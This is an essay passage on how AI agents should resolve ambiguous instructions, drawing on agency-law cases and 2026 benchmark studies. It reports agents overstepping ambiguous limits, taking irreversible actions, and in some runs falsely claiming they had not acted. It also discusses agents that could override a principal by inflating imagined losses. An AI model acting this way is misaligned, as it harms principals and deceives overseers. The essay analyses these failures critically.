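An agent that can open every file in the shop could keep looking for definitions indefinitely. O'Gorman's proposal for contract law suggests when it should stop. He would use the Hand formula, a test for carelessness from a 1947 American case, to decide whether a person had reason to know something. Under the formula, a person is careless if she omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm.

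Suppose correcting wrong labels on a batch of stock would cost $300. If the chance that the shopkeeper means markup is 3 in 10, the expected loss is $90. Even at 1 in 100, it is $3. Opening last year's price list takes the agent a few seconds, so it should open the list in both cases. Reading ten years of her correspondence to avoid an expected loss of $3 would be harder to justify, even if the agent could do it quickly, because searching her private letters would go beyond the purpose for which she gave it access.

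It makes sense to start with the files the agent needs for the job anyway, the record of the last similar job, and any document whose title suggests it sets out pricing rules. How much further to look depends on what the agent finds. In the earlier illustration, one price list raised the chance that the shopkeeper meant markup from 30 per cent to about 90. A second list with the same pattern would raise it to over 99 per cent if she made it independently, but would add almost nothing if she copied it from the first. After two independent lists, a third would hardly matter.

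The second list might instead show a $30 item at $60 under "50 per cent margin". The agent then has evidence that the shop uses both senses. It should check who made each list and when. If that doesn't explain the difference, the agent has clear notice that her instruction could mean either price, and more files of the same kind may not help.

Developers often divide a job among several agents, so the agent that reads the files may not be the one that changes the prices. One agent might study the shopkeeper's folder and then tell another, which has never seen the old sheet, to "reprice the stock at a 50 per cent margin". Commercial law deals with the same problem in companies, where one employee opens the letter and another makes the deal. Under Iowa's version of the Uniform Commercial Code (Iowa Legislature, 2007), a company has notice of information from the time that information would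 have reached the person handling the transaction if the company had exercised due diligence. Due diligence means keeping "reasonable routines" for passing on significant information and reasonably complying with them. The Michigan Legislature's *MCL 556 202A* (2023) defines reasonable diligence in nearly the same words for organisations that deal with powers of attorney.

By this standard, the shopkeeper's agents have notice as a group if an ordinary routine would have passed the sheet's meaning from the first agent to the second. Under the Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent is also responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The first agent should therefore pass on what it learned about "margin" with the task, or replace the word and tell the second agent to charge one and a half times the cost.

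## When to ask the principal, and what to ask

Suppose the agent has searched the shop's folder and found nothing about how the shopkeeper uses "margin". It still thinks $80 is the more likely price for a $40 item, but only she can confirm it. Asking would take up her time and delay the repricing, so the agent has to decide whether her answer is worth it.

### What a question is worth

The agent should ask when the expected loss from acting on its best reading is greater than the burden of asking, and the answer will settle the matter. The expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause.

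Suppose she has 100 of the $40 items, and there is a 0.7 chance that she means "margin" as accountants use it. If the agent charges $80 when she meant $60, she loses $300 in sales because some customers stay away. If it charges $60 when she meant $80, she loses $20 on each item, or $2,000 in all.

| What the agent does | Loss if she meant $80 (chance 0.7) | Loss if she meant $60 (chance 0.3) | Expected loss |
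|---|---|---|---|
| Charges $80 | $0 | $300 | $90 |
| Charges $60 | $2,000 | $0 | $1,400 |

Without an answer, the agent's best choice is to charge $80, which has an expected loss of $90. A correct answer would remove that loss, so the question is worth asking if it costs her less than $90 in time and delay. A text message she can answer in a minute almost certainly costs less than that.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the rule in a general form. Let b stand for the agent's beliefs about what the principal wants, and V(b) for the expected value of its best action under those beliefs. For a question q, V_post(b, q) is the expected value of its best action after it hears the answer, averaged over the answers it might get. The value of the question is then

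VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b).

For each question it could ask, the agent subtracts the cost of asking from this value. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts at once if no result is above zero. In the shop, V(b) is −$90 and V_post is zero, so the question is worth $90.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One of those alternatives kept asking until the model's confidence in its best action passed a fixed threshold.

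The shop example shows how a confidence threshold can go wrong. Suppose the agent finds last year's price list and becomes about 90 per cent sure that she means $60. It is more confident than before, when it was 70 per cent sure she meant $80, but asking is now more valuable. Charging $60 carries a 10 per cent chance of the $2,000 mistake, which is an expected loss of about $200. If the agent asked only when it was less than 80 per cent confident, it would ask when the answer was worth $90 but not when it was worth about $200.

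The model also has to supply the probabilities for this method. If it assigns markup a probability of 1 in 100, a question comes out as worth $3, and if it omits markup, the result is zero. Since models can repeat the same wrong reading with confidence, the agent should base its probabilities on evidence of how people like the principal use the word. The method also values only the next question, and only for the current task. If the shopkeeper reprices similar stock every month, a single answer could save her $90 each time, as long as the agent stores it.

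The answer must also be reliable. Suppose she skims the question and gives the wrong price one time in ten, whichever price she meant. If the agent follows her answer, the expected loss is $149 (0.07 × $2,000 plus 0.03 × $300), which is worse than charging $80 without asking. Asking helps here only if she answers wrongly less than about 6 per cent of the time. Agency law ordinarily expects the agent to ask once it should have noticed two readings, so if careless answers are likely, the agent should make the question clearer rather than skip it.

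### Assistance games and hidden tasks

The same reasoning underlies assistance games, a model of cooperation between people and machines developed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues. The person and the machine both try to get the person what she wants, but only she knows what that is, so the machine treats her words and actions as evidence about it. The machine has a reason to ask questions only while it is uncertain what she wants, and it will ask whenever the answer is likely to improve its choice enough to justify the trouble of asking. It therefore needs no separate rule telling it to ask.

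Two assumptions matter for the shop. The first is that the principal knows what she wants, which isn't true of the shopkeeper who picked up "50 per cent margin" at a trade fair. The second is that the machine has a good model of how she expresses what she wants. If the agent assumes that she uses "margin" as accountants do, it will take her instruction as strong evidence that she wants $80 and become more certain of the wrong price.

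An assistance game treats the principal's answer as evidence, which other evidence could in principle outweigh. For an agent in the legal sense, the answer is also a new instruction. If she says "$60" and plainly understood the question, the agent should charge $60, even if it had thought $80 was much more likely.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around a similar idea. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes a decision-maker who acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. Here the hidden part is the task the user has in mind. The model sees only the conversation, and at each turn it either keeps talking or commits to a task.

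In one example, a simulated user wants a particular toy excavator and begins with "I need something to keep him busy". After every turn, the researchers had the model rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate thread, to track its beliefs without giving it hints. They did this for shopping, professional work and command-line tasks.

When the opening requests were as abstract as this one, 14 models ranked the right task first in an average of 22 per cent of conversations about shopping, 28 per cent of those about professional work and 32 per cent of those about command-line tasks, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. They scored between 81 and 88 per cent on shopping when the request was complete, so most of their failures there came from not finding out what the user wanted. People scored 48 per cent in a study in the same setting. Dai and colleagues report that this beat every model,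 although Qwen3.5-35B scored 54 per cent on shopping and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61 per cent on command-line tasks.

GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns on average in all three domains, and its conversations about shopping barely reduced its uncertainty. But longer conversations did not guarantee success, as Qwen3.5-9B averaged more than six turns and still picked the right product only 16 per cent of the time. The researchers ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

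### Questions that separate the readings

A shopkeeper would answer yes to "Do you mean margin?" whether they meant $80 or $60. The agent's odds stay at 7 to 3, so the question has no value by Dong and colleagues' formula. Asking it could do harm if the agent records the yes as confirmation of the accountants' sense.

The agent can ask the shopkeeper about a single case: "Should an item that cost $40 sell for $60 or $80?" Each reading of "margin" gives a different price, so her answer shows which one she means. She only has to recognise the price she expects, and she doesn't need to know any formula or suspect that "margin" has two senses.

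The agent has to choose its example carefully. At a 10 per cent margin, rounding can hide the difference between the readings, so her answer might not show which one she means. An answer can also fit more than one rule. If she prices a $40 item at $60, she may be adding half the cost to every item or a flat $20. Asking about a second item that cost $10 would distinguish the two, since its price would be $15 under the first rule and $30 under the second.

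Dong and colleagues restrict their agent to closed questions, such as yes-or-no or multiple choice, because it has to predict every possible answer. Closed questions are also quick to answer. But if the options leave out the meaning the principal intended, the principal may pick the closest one, so the agent should add "or something else".

The franchisee's contract requires a 50 per cent margin, but she would guess that this means a price of $60. If the agent only asked her to choose between $60 and $80, she would choose wrongly, and the agent would mistake her false belief about the contract for a decision about the price. It would be better to explain where the two prices come from: "As accountants work it out, a 50 per cent margin on a $40 item makes the price $80. Adding half the cost makes it $60. Which should I use?" The owner can still answer "$60" at once, and the franchisee now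 has a reason to think of her contract. An agent that has seen the contract should mention it.

Adding other questions to the same message, for instance about rounding or which items to include, can make the reply unclear. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for faults in the questions that agents asked during long tasks. The most common problem was poor question quality, mainly because agents combined several questions into one. A busy shopkeeper who gets three questions together may reply "yes, fine", and the agent can't tell which she has answered.

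A paraphrase restates the instruction in other words, such as "You want half of the selling price to be profit, is that right?" It gives a rule for the whole stock, which a single example price cannot do. But the new wording may be just as ambiguous as the old. "You want to make 50 per cent on each item" is as unclear as "50 per cent margin". A paraphrase also offers only one reading, and the principal has to do some algebra to see that it isn't the one she meant. Adding an example price helps with both problems.

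Before it changes the till, the agent can also show her a preview, such as a list of ten items with their costs and proposed prices. A preview can reveal problems neither of them had thought of, such as boxes on which the manufacturer has printed "$70". She might approve a list that shows only the accountants' prices, because $80 is a plausible price for an item that cost $40, so the list should also have a column with the prices under the other reading.

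Some indirect evidence suggests that people's reactions to a result help. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a collection of tasks in ordinary desktop software, and compared the original instructions with three kinds of help.

| Tasks on which the agent succeeded all three times | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
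|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Instruction clarified beforehand | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it had failed | 56% | 67% | 50% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63% | 71% | 63% |

Agents did best when a simulated user explained what was wrong with a failed attempt. Some of the gain came from having more attempts, but the explanation added another 4 to 13 percentage points. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that some ambiguities become apparent only when an agent carries out the task. A failed attempt in a test environment harms nobody, and a preview gives a shopkeeper a similar chance to object before a customer pays the wrong price. However, the simulated user had access to the evaluation results, while the shopkeeper has only her own idea of what the prices should be.

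### How often agents ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. But when given only the question, the models nearly always answered it. Even the models that asked for clarification most often, from the Claude family, did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions.

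These figures probably overstate the gap, because most models also called many of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that labelled every question ambiguous would score 100 per cent on the first test without being able to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The models are also old by now, and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5. Giving them relevant passages from Wikipedia made them even less likely to ask. If newer agents behave the same way, an agent that has just read several of the shop's files may be less likely to ask about "margin", even if none of the files explains it.

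Newer agents ask much more often when they have a tool to ask with. Pu and colleagues made 285 incomplete tasks by taking tasks from three existing benchmarks and removing one or two pieces of information from each. The agents could ask a simulated user who knew what was missing.

| Runs in which the agent asked | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
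|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

The answers helped with tool use. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47 per cent of the incomplete tasks in at least one of three attempts when it couldn't ask questions, and 78 per cent when it could. GPT-5.2 improved from 42 to 74 per cent.

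How often a model asks depends heavily on the test. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues ran 100 sessions with each of three models on incomplete office tasks from the same collection, again with a tool for asking. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues found rates of 87, 79 and 32 per cent for the same models on office work. The two studies used different selections of tasks, so a developer shouldn't assume either set of rates will hold in a shop.

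In ordinary conversation, recent models still tend to answer before asking questions. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, had models talk to a simulated user about ambiguous general-knowledge questions, database queries and charts. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made between 0.8 and 1.2 wrong assumptions per conversation, and rarely asked anything irrelevant or repetitive. One possible reason these results differ from Pu and colleagues' is that models take a tool called "ask_user" as a hint that questions are welcome.

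*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined dialogues in which one person follows another's instructions, such as "that but on the other side". The followers seldom asked directly about ambiguous wording and preferred to act on an assumption. Some of the ambiguities caused confusion that had to be cleared up later. Language models given the same dialogues sometimes asked straight away.

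### When an answer comes too late

Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before it finds that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Much as with "margin", both senses of "quarter" are precise, and nothing in the instruction looks incomplete.

To measure how quickly an answer loses its value, the researchers stopped the agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information at a fixed point in each task. They worded it as an afterthought from the user: "By the way, I should have mentioned…" The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts. A missing goal means the agent didn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it didn't know which data or file to use.

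| When the information arrived | Tool use, missing goal | Tool use, missing input | Code repair, missing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal barely helped unless it came early. In the code-repair tasks, agents that learned the goal 90 per cent of the way through still did much better than those that never learned it, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than none at all. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between rows are weak evidence.

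When the agents could choose, they asked late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through a task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. An agent repricing the shop might have printed half the labels before it asked.

The best time for the agent to ask is after it has read the files for the job, which might make the question unnecessary, and before it does anything that is hard to undo. An answer can improve only what the agent can still change. If half of the stock has sold at $80 before the agent asks, and losses build up evenly, the answer can save at most $45 of the $90 loss. The pricing formula affects every label, so the agent should settle it before printing the first one.

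### Missing details and misunderstood words

Most of these experiments test whether an agent notices that something is missing, but nothing is missing from "Reprice the stock at a 50 per cent margin". Pu and colleagues explicitly exclude requests with several valid interpretations, and Gulati and colleagues took their tasks from the same collection. Dai and colleagues' simulated users start with requests like "something to keep him busy", which a model can hardly fail to recognise as vague.

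In one side experiment, Pu and colleagues either deleted a detail from a task or replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". The vague phrases could be harder for agents, which often made confident but wrong assumptions about them, whereas a deletion could alert an agent that it needed to ask. A familiar word used in a private sense gives an agent even less sign that it needs to ask, so the ask rates for incomplete tasks probably overstate how often the same agents would ask about "margin".

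Su and Cardie, and Dutta and colleagues, used questions with several valid readings. In one of Dutta and colleagues' examples, "seniority" could mean age, rank or joining date. This is close to the shopkeeper's case, but many of the general-knowledge questions are ambiguous about which person, year or version the user means. The simulated users also don't have their own meaning for a word that specialists use differently.

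Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, come closest to testing specialist terms. They collected three junior researchers' conversations with an AI research agent and found 176 cases in which a researcher had to add information to a first question. In 37 per cent of these, the first question lacked a technical term. They then replaced technical terms in existing test questions with everyday words, such as "pain relievers" for "NSAIDs" and "a fungus" for *Duddingtonia flagrans*.

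Three research agents asked for clarification in 0 to 9.5 per cent of runs on these questions, depending on the agent and the benchmark. On two of the three benchmarks, all three agents' answers covered significantly less of what the original question required. When asked about the trapping nets of "a fungus", one agent also wrote about other species, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. But when "a base" replaced "sodium hydroxide" in another question, the same agent still discussed sodium hydroxide and scored higher than on the original question.

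Unlike the shopkeeper, who uses the specialists' word but wants something else, these users want the specialists' meaning but don't know the word for it. An agent can respond to "a fungus" by asking "Which one?", but nothing in "50 per cent margin" prompts a similar question.

Researchers could test her case with a simulated user who prices everything at cost plus half and calls it margin. The agent would receive only her instruction and a list of costs. The simulated user should truthfully answer "yes" to "Do you mean margin?" and "$60" when asked the price of an item that costs $40. The test would show whether the agent asks and whether its question could have revealed the misunderstanding.

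### The cost of asking too much

The agent should not query every term, because asking has drawbacks. Pu and colleagues list three: it interrupts the user, it delays the agent while it waits for a reply, and users lose trust in an agent that asks too often. They tested how Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded when they described the user's time as more or less valuable. "Gain" here is the number of percentage points that asking added to the agent's average progress through a task.

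| What the researchers told the agent | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy, so interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing about the user's time | 186 | 23.3 |
| The user is working on other things but can answer | 241 | 23.8 |
| The user is waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The 62 extra questions in the second row added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. The agent seems to have put its most useful questions first, so a principal who says she is busy loses some accuracy, but the interruptions she avoids are mostly of little value.

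When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected an ambiguity, its wrong assumptions on general-knowledge questions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but its accuracy also fell slightly, from 63 to 60 per cent. The average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and questions that the model had already asked or the user had already resolved rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation. In some conversations, the model kept asking about ever finer variants of a point the user had settled. In others, it had already inferred the right meaning but asked for confirmation anyway.

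The same instruction worked better on charts, where a table of data limits the possible readings, and the share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions rose from 20 to 30 per cent. Dutta and colleagues also wrote a more selective prompt based on the mistakes in earlier conversations. On general-knowledge questions, that share was 39 per cent with the selective prompt, 32 per cent with no instruction and 25 per cent with the instruction to always ask. Because they developed the prompt on conversations from the same benchmarks, it might help less elsewhere.

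All of these figures come from simulated users, who read the tenth question as carefully as the first. A real shopkeeper may lose patience. If too many questions about "cost", "stock" and "discount" lead her to answer the one about "margin" carelessly, her answer could easily be wrong more than 6 per cent of the time, and above that rate asking does more harm than charging $80. The agent should therefore ask only about terms whose possible senses would change the result enough to matter. When several terms are in doubt, one preview can often replace several questions. Five well-chosen rows, each showing an item, the cost the agent used and the price under each reading of "margin", would let her check how it interpreted "stock", "cost" and "margin" all at once.

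## Acting without an answer, and who bears the loss

Suppose the shopkeeper is on a long flight, a sale starts in the morning, and nobody has answered the agent's message asking whether a $40 item should sell for $60 or $80. The agent may have to choose, and if it picks the wrong price, somebody will lose money. Merchants faced the same problem when their agents worked overseas and letters took weeks to arrive.

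### When a reasonable guess protects the agent

An agent who honestly and reasonably reads an instruction one way may act on that reading without breaching its contract, even if the principal meant something else. The principal then bears the loss. This rule comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), and the UK Supreme Court treated it as a general principle of agency law in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). American courts have cited it too. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, a New York dispute about a ship's cargo, the court explained that a principal cannot "disown and dishonor" what an agent did in good faith on a permissible reading.

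*Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a 1921 case from Ceylon, illustrates the rule. Samuel Weiss, a London merchant, telegraphed his agent, Gordon Bonas, to get a coconut oil seller to renew an expired offer. Bonas thought he was also meant to accept the renewed offer, so he did. The court held Weiss to the purchase. The seller could also enforce the contract, so Weiss could not escape it by blaming his agent's reading.

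The rule protects only an agent who acts reasonably, which sometimes means asking the principal first. In *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Robert Goff said in the Court of Appeal that an agent can normally expect to act on its instructions "without more". He added that if the ambiguity is plain on the face of the document, it may be right to have the principal clear it up before acting, if time permits, "especially with the facilities of modern communications available to him".

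An instruction can also be unclear because it conflicts with other facts. The UK Supreme Court recounts a 1920s case in which a customer named Hilton telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal thought the bank should have checked with him. The House of Lords disagreed on the facts, but did not question that a bank must take reasonable care over an unclear instruction.

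An agent that knows both senses of "margin" can see the ambiguity, so it should at least try to ask which is meant, as Leahy's stockbroker should have done. Once it has asked and waited as long as the job allows, it has a much better claim to protection.

### Two banks and two unclear instructions

An agent may not be able to wait for an answer. Banks face this problem with letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller who hands over certain documents. The bank has to accept or reject the documents promptly. If its instructions are ambiguous, it may interpret them in a reasonable way, according to a judgment quoted in *Fortis Bank S.A /N.V & Anor v Indian Overseas Bank*.

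In *Credit Agricole Indosuez v Muslim Commercial Bank* (2000), the unclear instruction was a badly drafted form, which the journal note *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits* describes. One section listed the required documents beside six boxes, four of them marked with a cross. None of the four marked items mentioned a weight list or a certificate of origin. Another section contained 18 miscellaneous "Special Conditions". Under the ninth, the seller was to send copies of several documents by courier, including a weight list and a certificate of origin.

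Credit Agricole, which had added its own promise to pay, accepted documents that included neither. Muslim Commercial Bank, which had issued the credit, then rejected them. The Court of Appeal held that the rejection was wrong. Credit Agricole's reading was reasonable, and the court considered going back to ask impracticable. The loss therefore fell on the bank that had written the form.

*Equitable Trust Company of New York v. Dawson Partners, Ltd* (1927) had the opposite outcome. Dawson was buying goods from a seller in Batavia, now Jakarta, and wanted the bank to pay only against a certificate of quality from "experts who are sworn brokers". The instruction went by coded cable, and the code word could mean either one expert or several. The bank paid on a certificate from one expert, and the seller was a fraud. The King's Bench Division found for the bank, but the Court of Appeal and then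 the House of Lords found for Dawson.

One way to reconcile the two results is to ask who introduced the ambiguity. Muslim Commercial Bank wrote the confusing form itself. Dawson clearly asked for "experts", and the plural became uncertain only when the banks put the request into code.

Software agents can lose a meaning in the same way if one shortens the shopkeeper's "50 per cent margin on cost" to "50 per cent margin" when passing it to another. The shopkeeper didn't create that ambiguity, so whoever supplies the two agents should bear the loss.

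In the Dawson case, Viscount Sumner also warned that a bank that does as it is told is safe, but "if it departs from the conditions laid down, it acts at its own risk". The High Court of Justice quoted this warning in *Swotbooks.com Ltd v Royal Bank of Scotland Plc* (2011), where experienced bank staff had accepted one letter from a courier, covering 10,641 packages, when the credit called for a transport document. The judge held that the letter did not comply. An agent given an unclear instruction may choose between its possible meanings, but may not substitute something it considers just as good.

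### Acting on the less likely reading

So far the agent has looked for the meaning it has most reason to accept. When nobody can confirm that meaning, the size of the possible losses also matters.

Another case has the same 100 items and losses as the earlier calculation, but the evidence points towards markup, so there is only a 0.2 chance that she means margin in the accountants' sense.

| What the agent does | Loss if she meant $80 (chance 0.2) | Loss if she meant $60 (chance 0.8) | Expected loss |
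|---|---|---|---|
| Charges $80 | $0 | $300 | $240 |
| Charges $60 | $2,000 | $0 | $400 |

The agent should charge $80, although it thinks she probably meant $60. If p is the chance that she means true margin, the expected loss is $2,000p from charging $60 and $300(1 − p) from charging $80. These are equal when p is 300/2,300, or about 13 per cent, so $60 is the better price to set without an answer only when p is below that. For example, if last year's price list has made the agent 90 per cent sure that she means markup, it should charge $60.

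*Ireland v Livingston* doesn't straightforwardly cover an agent that charges $80 here. The rule protects someone who acts on the sense in which he understands the instruction, and this agent thinks the other sense is four times as likely. The better justification is that she would probably want the agent to avoid the larger loss until she can answer. Someone who isn't sure whether his manager told him to shred some papers will keep them until he can check, even if he thinks she probably did.

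This justification holds only while the agent is unsure what she meant. When she lands and replies "$60", the agent should change the price at once. It should also not record "margin means profit over selling price" as her definition, because it chose $80 for safety, without knowing what she meant.

### Whose losses count

An agent could easily abuse this reasoning. Suppose it is 99.8 per cent sure that she means $60, but convinces itself that underpricing the stock would ruin the shop and cost her $200,000. Charging $60 then has an expected loss of $400, against about $299 for charging $80. By imagining a large enough loss, the agent could override almost anything she asked for.

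Three restrictions would prevent most of this. The agent should compare only prices that she may have meant, along with temporary measures such as leaving the old price in place. That rules out $65 to cover her rent and $85 to match the shop across the road. It should measure what she would lose if each reading were correct, judging by her aims and not by its own view of how a shop should be run. It should stop comparing once it knows what she means, and should not ignore the definition she gave last week because of a remote possibility that she has changed her usage since.

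*Philipp* is a harsh example of the last restriction. Fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000, most of their life savings, to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She instructed the bank in person to make two payments, and it telephoned her to confirm before each one. She argued that the bank should have refused to pay if it had reasonable grounds to believe she was being deceived. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument because a bank's duty of care applies when it interprets an unclear instruction but does not allow it to judge whether a clear one is wise.

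Her instruction to the bank was clear, though the bank arguably should have done more to warn her. An AI agent that suspects a fraud should certainly warn its principal. But if it calls a clear instruction ambiguous because it dislikes the likely result, it is making the principal's decision for her.

### What the agent can do in the meantime

The agent can usually do part of the job without guessing while it waits for an answer, because much of the work is the same on either reading of "margin". It can check the cost of each item, set aside the boxes with a printed price, and prepare one list at $60 and another at $80. When the shopkeeper answers, the agent can load the right list in seconds.

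If the agent has to set a price before then, it should prefer one it can undo. An item left unsold at $80 can still be sold at $60 tomorrow, but the agent can't ask a customer who paid $60 for another $20. This favours $80 for stock that keeps. It might not for strawberries, which soon spoil, because charging too much could then lose more money than charging too little.

The agent can also limit how much depends on the guess. If it reprices ten items for the morning and leaves the other 90 unchanged, the most she can lose by underpricing falls from $2,000 to $200. Where possible, it should show the new prices on electronic shelf labels, which are easier to change than printed ones. It should hold off on anything it cannot undo, such as advertising the new prices or signing a contract to supply a hotel.

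Waiting can also lose her money, say $50 in sales for each day without a new price. If she lands tonight, waiting is clearly better than an expected loss of $240. If she is at sea for two weeks, waiting would cost $700, so it makes more sense to charge $80 provisionally. A supplier's offer that expires at midnight is harder to handle, because letting it lapse is also irreversible. The agent then has to compare the loss from missing the offer with the loss from accepting it on the wrong terms.

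Whatever it does, the agent should put its assumption at the top of its report: "I have priced ten of the $40 items at $80, taking 'margin' as a share of the selling price. If you meant half of the cost, they should be $60. The other 90 are unchanged." Without the last sentence, she may assume that the job is finished. A report that reads only "50 per cent margin applied" would hide the assumption she needs to check.

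If she reads the report and doesn't object, her silence is some evidence that she approves. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), agents had a document that could reasonably be read as letting them make provisional contracts, which would bind their principals unless the principals gave notice that they would not perform. The court held that a jury could infer the principals' assent if they failed to object within a reasonable time. But her silence shows nothing if she is still on a plane and hasn't read the report, so the agent should not treat its guess as approved merely because a deadline it set has passed.

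### How current agents act on unclear instructions

Recent experiments suggest that agents are not yet good at any of this. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting access permissions and producing reports from logs. Each task had a complete version and six versions that left the goal, the context or the limits on the agent's actions ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted the tasks in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents could ask questions, but nobody answered them, much as when a principal is out of reach.

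| What was unclear | Runs that finished the task | Runs that kept within the limits | Runs that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

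The last row is the least surprising, since an agent can't be expected to follow a rule it was never given. The row above it is more worrying. When the limits were ambiguous, agents finished the task nearly as often as they did with complete instructions, but overstepped the intended limits in more than half of the runs. In one such task, the instructions prohibited "clearly secret" material but described profile-reading tools as resources for the job. A cautious agent could have avoided the profiles until someone confirmed that it was allowed to use them.

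Completion rates for unclear goals are low partly because some agents rightly stopped to ask and so could not finish. But across the six unclear versions, agents requested clarification in only 26.6 per cent of runs in a harness called NullClaw and 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses. Huang and colleagues estimated that if the agents that asked had received complete instructions, success would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent where the goal was missing, but only from 33.7 to 36.8 per cent where the limits were ambiguous. They recommend that harnesses let agents ask about an unresolved point before taking any action that depends on it.

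The same agent could also succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another. In the Codex harness, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36.1 per cent of the unclear tasks, but all three times on only 9.7 per cent. A principal who sees one good result therefore has little assurance that the next will be good.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents hold back, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one version of each pair and refuse or ask in the other, which differs by a single change, such as an ambiguous instruction or conflicting evidence. An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero.

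Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5 per cent, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4. GPT-4o was last with 33.0. On the pairs with ambiguous actions, GLM-5 scored highest with 53.3 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 33.3. On average, models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 per cent of those where they should not. They were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved such a change and 61.8 per cent of those that were only requests for information.

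Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6 per cent of the runs in which an agent should have held back, it acted anyway and then claimed that it hadn't. That share is small, but such a false assurance would stop a shopkeeper from checking her prices in time to correct them.

The two benchmarks are limited evidence about "margin". Language models helped write the tasks in both, and neither has results for the newest flagship models, such as GPT-6 Astra. Both also give little credit for sensible compromises between acting and waiting. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, an agent that carried out the critical action fails even if the step was provisional and the agent clearly reported its assumption. An agent that priced ten items at $80, held the other 90 and told the shopkeeper why could therefore fail.

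Still, if models aren't more careful when an action would change the world, developers shouldn't rely on them to hold back irreversible steps. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks an action when the agent lacks a clear specification, verification or authority. The agent must then ask, check further or hand the job to someone else. In the shop, the till system could let the agent draft an advertisement but not send it until the shopkeeper had approved a sample price.

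### When the agent cannot pay for its mistakes

When a human agent misreads an instruction, who pays depends partly on whether his reading was reasonable. If he reasonably takes "margin" to mean profit as a share of the selling price, the shopkeeper bears the $300 loss. If he ignores a price list that shows she means markup, she may be able to recover the $300 from him, as Leahy avoided paying for his broker's mistake.

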